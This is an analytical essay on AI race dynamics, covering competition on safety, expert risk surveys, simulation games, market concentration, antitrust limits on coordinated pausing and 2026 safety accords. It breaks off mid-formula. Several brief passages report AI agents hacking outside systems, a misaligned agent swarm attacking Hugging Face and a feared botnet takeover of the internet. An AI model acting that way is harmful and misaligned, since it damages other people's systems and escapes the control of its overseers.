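Anthropic has long argued that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's aim as a *race to the top*, in which Anthropic would show that this is possible and AI companies would compete on safety. Rivals would then have to become more careful to keep up, much as carmakers had to improve crash protection once buyers began to compare it.

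Some evidence suggests that rivals copy one another's precautions. In the same framework that lets it respond to careless rivals, OpenAI notes that two of the reports it now prepares on its models parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track.

In a newer example, Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in mid-November. The order of events fits a race to the top, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to invite inspection after the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers, rather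 than relying on them to imitate Anthropic.

The overall level of preparation gives less cause for optimism. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential threats, gave seven companies in the summer of 2025 for their plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic received a D, Google DeepMind a D−, and the other five an F. The institute had called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so it is not a neutral judge, and a single set of grades cannot show whether companies were improving. But several of the companies were promising AGI within a decade, and competition on safety had not yet produced a plan graded above a D.

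Customers also reward only the kinds of safety they can see. They may pay more for a model that obeys its instructions, but not for one whose developer waited six months for safety research to catch up.

Amodei now accepts much of this. He writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and that investing in safety is no longer enough unless companies also slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He thinks slowing down will require coordination across the industry. He has a commercial interest in what he says about competition, because Anthropic presents itself as the careful company and benefits if customers believe that care and success go together. His admission that a race to the top is insufficient is therefore more persuasive than his original claim. But he may have an interest in the admission too, since a common limit would also slow Anthropic's rivals.

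### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

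The experts assessed risks from the AI Risk Repository, including "Competitive dynamics". For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Competitive dynamics had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level at the top of the list with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave competitive dynamics an average 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and organisations carry on as they are (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). The interval covers only the uncertainty in measuring the experts' average opinion, which could itself be wrong.

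With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk, the figure fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops for any of the 24 risks. The experts may think the race is easier to manage than other dangers, but a high figure also has more room to fall. The study did not specify these efforts, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

These answers are a weak test of whether developers cut safety. The description the experts received already stated that racing increases the risk of releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". They judged how much harm this would do and were not asked to show that it happens.

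The choice of experts may also have raised the numbers. They rated severity only for risks in their own fields, where they may be especially worried. When each picked three main concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the top five. Perhaps they saw the race as a cause of other harms, such as cyberattacks, and picked those instead. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

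### What happens in simulated races

Unlike observers of real companies, the organisers of a role-playing game can compare what a company promises with what it decides in private. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players acted as the governments of the United States and China, or as companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and tried to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. Afterwards, an interviewer helped the three lead facilitators identify recurring patterns.

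The companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when dealing with governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so no single team won.

As nations competed in the game, companies typically sided with their home governments, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the other from deploying its AI. Players found it hard to cooperate unless a government stepped in, for example by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety.

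The companies in the game behaved much as people fear real developers will, but the game's designers built it around a race, partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks. Players could not lose real money, jobs or lives. They also knew the game would end after a few hours, so they had less reason to protect a reputation than a company that expects to stay in business. The findings come from the facilitators' reflections, not from a comparison of games with and without rivals, so they cannot show how much of the behaviour the rivalry caused.

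### How one could find out

It is also hard to tell whether competition causes real companies to cut safety. A developer that shortens its tests after a rival's launch might have done so anyway because its tools had improved or its investors were impatient, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the rival.

Disclosure is also selective. Companies have good reason to announce that they held back a dangerous model, but little reason to announce that a manager overruled the safety staff and released one. Leaks tend to have the opposite bias, since employees rarely tell journalists that a safety review went well. A count of the public cases on each side would therefore reflect who talks to the press more than how developers behave.

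Unexpected launches by rivals help with part of this problem. Suppose a developer plans eight weeks of testing, and in the third week a rival releases a strong model without warning. The launch's timing has little to do with how safe the developer's own model is. If developers regularly cut their tests short after such launches but keep to their plans otherwise, competition is the likely cause. With several releases a year, a few years of records from several companies might be enough to detect a large effect.

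Researchers would need the planned and actual dates of each review, a list of the tests the developer dropped, and any requests for delay with management's answers. They would also need to know which serious problems appeared after release, because a shorter review that misses nothing may just be more efficient. Figures on the share of compute and staff devoted to safety would help them detect slower changes not tied to a particular launch.

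Companies hold almost all of this information. Evaluators who work inside them could collect and publish it, but only if they see the releases that were stopped as well as those that went ahead, and their agreements allow publication.

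## Does the race make the AI market less fair?

Competition between companies normally helps customers, and the AI race has brought them better models and lower prices. But the race can also reduce competition. As the cost of keeping up rises, some developers drop out or sell themselves to richer companies, and those that remain may own the chips, data centres or phones that a newcomer would need. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union have each looked into parts of this to find out whether companies are winning customers on merit or by shutting rivals out.

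### How a race can thin its own field

Each extra customer costs an AI developer little, as Dafoe pointed out. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, describe these economies of scale, along with economies of scope, which arise because one model can serve many trades. For example, a developer that has trained a model for programmers can also sell it to lawyers. Economies of scale and scope both favour large firms and may concentrate the market. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a stronger view from the research organisation RAND, that the market for large general-purpose models has features of a *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could, as with the water pipes under a street.

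Racing adds to these costs. Suppose that customers' payments leave $12 billion a year for training, and that a competitive model costs $1 billion a year. Up to twelve equal firms can cover their costs. If each firm then spends $4 billion for fear of falling behind, and customers pay no more in total, there is room for only three, even if nobody cheats. The effect is smaller if better models attract new customers. Investors who expect a large payoff may also cover losses for years, so a race can temporarily keep more firms in the market than it can support in the long run.

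Even a rich developer may struggle to get enough chips. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a study of deals between AI developers and cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The study quotes an employee of one cloud company complaining that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers". GPUs are the chips most used for AI. These customers were getting steep discounts, which encouraged them to hoard. A race gives them another reason to hoard, since rivals cannot use the chips they hold.

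The study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, in which the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. They received shares, a claim on some revenue and certain rights of control and exclusivity, while the developers promised to spend billions of dollars on their investors' cloud services. All three cloud companies also compete with their partners by building their own AI models, and the deals gave them confidential information about those partners' technology, customers and revenue. One cloud company called this a "multi-year crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure.

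A cloud company that is short of chips might favour its partner over other developers. The partner would also find it hard to leave, because it has promised to spend the money and because moving to different chips can take a long time. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said in its press release that such partnerships could deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI.

The study did not establish that competition had suffered, and its staff said the question was beyond its scope. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the facts about the deals but dismissed the staff's list of possible harms as speculation. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. Ferguson replaced Khan as chair later that month. In August, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law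 firm Troutman, still described the study's significance as uncertain.

Some investment is also circular. If company A invests in B, B in C, and C in A, all three can report new funding even though little money has come from outside. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace ties among about 9,700 organisations, partly so that others can look for such loops. The map leaves out private deals, and it covers large model developers best because the search began with 36 of them. A chipmaker may have good reasons to invest in a customer, so a loop is not proof of wrongdoing, but it does make it harder to tell how much demand for chips would remain if investors lost confidence.

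Businesses that use AI can also become dependent on a cloud company. On 8 December 2026, the European Commission brought Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places extra duties on large digital *gatekeepers*. According to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026), the Commission found that proprietary technical features make it hard for customers to switch, and that heavy investment in AI makes this harder still. Both companies have six months to comply, for instance by letting customers move their data out continuously. Cloud services had escaped the law until then because they sell mostly to businesses, which makes individual users hard to count.

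Britain has taken a gentler approach. In July 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the regulator consider special rules for Microsoft and Amazon. In March 2026, the CMA decided against this for now. It accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on making services work together and on the fees they charge for moving data out, as Tech Policy Press reported, and opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software instead.

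Developers can also gain customers by buying companies that already have them. SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, bought the coding tool Cursor. By early December it had renamed the tool Grok Build, after xAI's Grok models (*SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...*, DevOps.com, 2026). Cursor had let programmers choose among several companies' models, and SpaceX has a reason to steer them towards its own. But the purchase could also help a weaker developer catch up. In November, Elon Musk conceded that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as a model from Anthropic (*Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...*, International Business Times UK, 2026).

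### Who controls the way to the customer?

A good AI assistant is of little use to its developer if people never come across it. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) points out that most people carry only one phone, so the owner of its operating system controls access to these users. In July 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must open 11 Android features to rival AI services. The law entitles these rivals to the same access as Google's own services have.

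WhatsApp is another route to customers. In October 2025, its owner, Meta, banned rival general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, which left Meta AI as the only such assistant on the service. Meta let the others back in March 2026 but charged a fee that, in the European Commission's preliminary view, had the same effect as a ban. In June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while its investigation continues. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) notes that the Commission had ordered such measures only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

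Meta said it would appeal. It objected that OpenAI and other huge companies could now use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). OpenAI is large, but the order also covers small developers, and it only restores the terms Meta offered until October 2025. The Commission has yet to decide whether Meta broke the law.

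In search, the dispute is about the material that AI uses. Google's AI Overviews are machine-written summaries shown with its search results. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that five French publishers' associations complained about them in October 2026 to the Commission, which was already investigating. In June, Google had announced a way for publishers to opt out, and regulators then questioned publishers about it, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). If publishers can opt out only by losing readers from search, Google can get material on terms that no start-up could demand.

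### The most concentrated layers

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A single firm with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000, while four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In cloud computing, Kirkwood gives global shares of about 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google, which contribute 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421. Smaller providers add little, so the total stays below the 1,800 threshold.

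Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the index for the markets that supply AI, using figures available in July 2026. Concentration is modest in models and cloud services and much higher in the markets that supply them.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
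| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips, but the leader's share alone contributes 86² = 7,396.

The figure for models is the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers can send requests to many companies' models. Its users want to be able to switch, and its data leave out people who simply pay for ChatGPT, so the figure probably makes the market look more open than it is. Akimitsu does not measure applications. Many firms build products on AI models, but they often depend on a few companies' phones, search pages and messaging services to reach the public.

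A high index does not prove that a market is unfair. ASML, a Dutch company, holds its whole market because no other company makes a comparable machine. But a dominant supplier of a scarce product can decide who gets it first, which matters a great deal in a race. Akimitsu argues that competition law cannot reach the most concentrated layers because they are abroad or controlled by states. That is too sweeping for AI chips, where the leader, Nvidia, is American. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that the US Justice Department was investigating Nvidia in 2025 for alleged monopolistic practices.

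### Evidence that rivalry still works

In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that concentration did not seem to be a problem in AI. He counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and said that one overtook another on some test every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Korinek and Vipra counted at least 14 companies in October 2024, in a summary of their paper for INET, an economics institute. The two counts may be based on different definitions of the frontier, so they do not show that the field has shrunk.

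Five developers would be more than enough for healthy competition in most markets, but these five are not fully independent of one another. Google competes with Anthropic and has also invested in it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on cloud companies that build rival models. Baasch's count also leaves out the markets for chips and memory.

Prices are stronger evidence of competition. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. Some of this drop would have happened without rivals, because a monopolist also saves money when its technology improves, but it would have less reason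 to pass the savings on. The estimate is for a fixed level of ability, so the best models may still be expensive.

Open-weight models limit what developers can charge because any cloud company can run them, and customers can run them on their own machines. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that AI models are becoming a commodity, like electricity, and that the value will go to those who use them. The delivery company DoorDash plans to keep sensitive tasks with an American provider and give routine analysis to much cheaper Chinese open-weight models, according to Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

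This check on prices depends on companies that could stop publishing their models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino there were early signs that Chinese officials were debating whether to deny foreigners the most advanced models. Customers could keep the versions they had downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

### Should a national champion be spared?

A race between states gives large companies an argument against antitrust enforcement. They can say that only a few firms can afford to compete at the frontier, so a lawsuit or break-up that distracts one of them helps a foreign rival. Zuckerberg's prepared defence of Facebook relied on this idea. Ferguson made a related point in his statement on the FTC study, warning that regulation could drive AI development to hostile foreign states.

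Yet Ferguson also wrote that AI might be the biggest challenge yet to the dominance of the large technology companies, and that enforcers must stop these companies from controlling the newcomers. This is a serious problem for the national-champion argument, because if officials had shielded the leading technology firms of 2015 from all competition, those firms might have shut out the developers that now lead the race. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax all compete, so that country does not rely on a single champion either.

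The argument is stronger for some mergers than for the exclusion of rivals. Two struggling developers may need to merge to afford a frontier model, and a regulator that stopped them might leave the country with fewer capable firms. But Meta would not build worse AI if it had to let rival assistants onto WhatsApp. A government can enforce the law against excluding rivals without limiting how much a company spends on research.

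Concern for domestic industry can also encourage enforcement. According to Kirkwood, European cloud providers had only about 15% of their home market in 2024, and both of the EU's new cloud gatekeepers are American. European officials therefore have a political reason, as well as a legal one, to act against the two companies. This makes it easier for the companies to call the rules protectionist, though it does not make the findings about switching costs wrong.

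### Permission to release a model

National security can also affect which companies get to compete. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order that, Gioino reports, lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to take them offline worldwide.

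On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose identities it had already shared with the government. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the programme is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Congress had not explicitly authorised such a system. The administration finished its framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it.

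The administration presents the reviews as a voluntary check on national-security risks, especially cyberattacks. The risk is real, and OpenAI waited only 12 days. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to secrecy and discretion, which could let a president hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested, without giving a reason. The think tank does not say this has happened. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the government was acting on security concerns or out of hostility to the company.

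A public standard that applied to every developer would harm competition much less than secret standards do. When standards are secret, a company's success may depend on its relations with officials, and partners who receive a model early gain a head start over their competitors. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to name its standards and legal authority and to explain how a company can appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Bresnick agreed that such restrictions made the problem worse, but thought price was the main reason companies chose Chinese models.

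### Is distillation cheating?

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). A developer that distils a rival's model gets worked examples from a system that the rival spent years and billions of dollars improving.

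Reuters explained in November in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* that distillation is common and not illegal in itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models, so a customer who does this may be breaching a contract, but that contract may be hard to enforce against a company in China. Copyright may not help much either, because the US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

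They have a point, since developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But that does not address Anthropic's complaint about fraudulent accounts. A company that lies about who it is to get round a supplier's terms is not competing on merit, even if its training method is common.

The American developers' own position is somewhat awkward because they trained their models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Publishers now accuse Google of taking the value of their work in much the same way. A ban on using a product to build a competing one can also be a way to shut out rivals. The ban is easier to defend while customers have several good models to choose from.

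The harm from distillation depends on how much it has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. If it is the main reason, it also helps explain why customers can choose from so many cheap models. Stopping it would then let American developers earn more from their research, but it would weaken one of the main checks on their prices. Patents involve a similar trade-off, because they reward inventors by letting them charge more for a limited time.

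### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Large developers that ask for regulation are often accused of *regulatory capture*, which occurs when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. An established baker might campaign for costly oven inspections because she can afford them and the new shop across the road cannot. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller makes this accusation against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had proposed letting the US government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

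Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the tests, and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complicated compliance rules. Restrictions on open-weight models would also hurt small firms that cannot train their own models, because they would have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic.

However, a ten-person start-up is unlikely to train a frontier model, so rules for frontier models need not apply to it. Lawmakers can set a threshold to exempt such companies. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI passed in 2025, reserved its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably also afford to have the model tested.

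Miller's argument about open-weight models is harder to answer. A test that blocked their release would remove a cheap alternative to Anthropic's products, whatever Amodei's motives. Supporters of testing can reply that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so any check has to come before release. Both points are correct, and the right balance depends on how dangerous the model is. A rule that blocked only models capable of serious cyberattacks would leave most small firms with plenty of models to choose from, but a vague standard might discourage developers from publishing any.

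Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at his proposals, but it does not show that the danger is invented. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms have a selfish reason to want a common rule because the race endangers them too. Government control has not reliably favoured Anthropic either, since the Commerce Department forced its models offline in June.

The way officials write the rules gives more cause for suspicion. According to Gioino, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House framework and submitted edits. A White House official said the administration was consulting many other companies, but the public could see neither the draft nor the edits. Publishing both would show whether the largest developers had asked for stricter tests or for conditions that only they could meet. The government could also pay for the tests so their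 cost would not keep smaller developers out.

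## Does competition law stop developers from slowing down together?

If racing is dangerous, the obvious remedy is for developers to agree to slow down. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to do less, because customers usually lose out when companies stop competing, and a cartel can always claim to be acting in the public interest.

In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. Less than three months later, customers sued four developers, alleging that they had agreed to slow down.

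### The American and European tests

In the United States, the main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts interpret the law as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, or automatically. If two bakers fix the price of a loaf, a court will not ask whether they had a good reason. Agreements to divide up customers or restrict output are usually illegal *per se* too. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. Two bakers who share a delivery van would probably pass, since both can then sell bread more cheaply.

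Both tests apply only to agreements, so a company may slow down by itself, and it may watch its rivals before deciding. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that courts have refused to treat such unspoken coordination as a violation of Section 1.

Even under the rule of reason, developers probably could not defend an agreement to slow down by arguing that the lives it saved outweighed the loss of competition. They would have to show that the agreement helped competition, for instance by making possible a product that customers would otherwise not trust enough to buy. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a society of engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because it said cheap work would be dangerous. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on basic antitrust policy,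 and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) quotes those words as a warning to AI developers.

The European Union's rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It bans agreements, and looser forms of coordination, that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its list of examples includes limits on "technical development". But Article 101 also exempts an agreement if the companies can prove four things:

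- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- The companies still face or offer real competition.

EU competition law leaves more room for benefits such as safety than American law does. In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because it would reduce pollution. The Commission can also punish companies that collude to be less careful. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. AI developers that secretly agreed to keep their safeguards to the legal minimum would risk similar punishment.

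### Four kinds of agreement

Hua and Belfield (2021), in the law review article *AI & Antitrust*, examined proposals for cooperation between AI developers under EU law. They argued that companies could avoid much of the conflict with competition law by taking it into account when they design their cooperation. How much this helps depends on what the companies want to agree on. No court has ruled on any of the four agreements below, so the table gives only likely outcomes.

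| Agreement | Section 1 (US) | Article 101 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Common testing standard | Rule of reason, lawful unless it shuts out rivals | Probably lawful if open to all |
| Joint release delay | Could be automatically illegal | Probably needs the exemption |
| Cap on training or capability | Could be automatically illegal | Needs the exemption, which would be hard to prove |

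**Sharing safety research.** In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's public models and published what they found. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, because the developer could fix problems before release, but it is legally riskier. A company that examines a rival's next model learns roughly what it can do and when it will go on sale, and two companies that know this about each other can more easily avoid competing. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason. It also lets participants limit damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times the loss.

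Developers could also agree on a common testing standard. The same American statute protects organisations that write technical standards, but large developers could harm competition by choosing tests that their own models pass easily and a competitor's do not. In the EU, a standard is less likely to break competition law if any company may help write it and none has to follow it, although a voluntary standard also does less to slow a race.

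**A joint release delay.** Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a scheme called *coordinated pausing*. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on that model and on similar ones. Other developers hear of the failure and stop work on their own similar models until the danger has been investigated and certain safety thresholds are met. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* goes through four legal forms the scheme could take:

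- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
- The developers sign a contract to pause together. A court could well treat this as an automatically illegal restriction of output.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure anywhere. One company's failure would still hold back another's product, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help in arguing for the rule of reason.
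- A law requires the pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Developers might cite a Supreme Court case on college football to argue that an agreement to slow down is not automatically illegal. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case because teams cannot sell a game unless they agree on the size of the field and the number of players. The comparison is weak, since companies have sold AI models for years without agreeing on when to release them. It would be stronger if governments or insurers refused to accept any frontier model that had not been through a common pause.

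**A cap on training or capability** applies before any model has failed a test, and it restricts research as well as sales. In the EU, the developers would have to show that the cap was indispensable, meaning they could not achieve the same safety separately. In Gan's model, restraint by a single lab achieves far less than a common rule, which supports their case, but a regulator would want evidence from real companies. The developers could address the fourth condition by continuing to compete on price, service and everything they build below the cap.

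Developers may also be able to slow down without any agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace each other without a contract as long as they have reliable news of each other's progress. Independent evaluators could supply that news by publishing their findings. Each company would still have to decide separately how to respond, and a private message promising restraint could turn lawful caution into an illegal agreement.

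### From an essay to an accord

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including senior executives, published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

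On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks, but that an extra year or two would now be far more useful.

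He proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier developer, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He conceded that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

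Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They seek to represent subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) sets out their case. They say that the companies agreed on 12 September to make slower progress than competition would have produced, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July statement as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier. They accept that each company may slow down alone and that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption, but they object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint.

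The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Three executives publicly welcomed a proposal, but its author had said that parts of it needed government support, and nobody had named a speed or a date. OpenAI also released a new flagship model two months later. Still, the case shows that developers have reason to be nervous, because private plaintiffs can sue even if federal officials promise not to intervene.

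President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and spoke of a "conspiracy". On 29 September, however, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that frontier developers should have:

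1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

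The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which is the kind of cooperation that competition law tolerates best. The accord sets no limit on the speed of development and no penalty for breaking it, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee would help in such a case only if somebody told it about the warnings and it was willing to overrule the executives.

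Outside evaluators have a similar weakness. Karpf's main objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is that a company can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily, whereas banks admit resident supervisors because the government makes them. An evaluator who sits among much better-paid Anthropic engineers may also hope to become one. Public funding and a right to publish would answer part of this objection, but they would not stop a company from withdrawing access.

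### Paris, and two plans for limits

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so the Paris Call does no more to slow developers down than the White House accord does.

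The same month, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. A statute would remove the antitrust problem and also bind developers that never wanted to join an agreement.

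On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model reads N words and gives each actual next word a probability pᵢ, then

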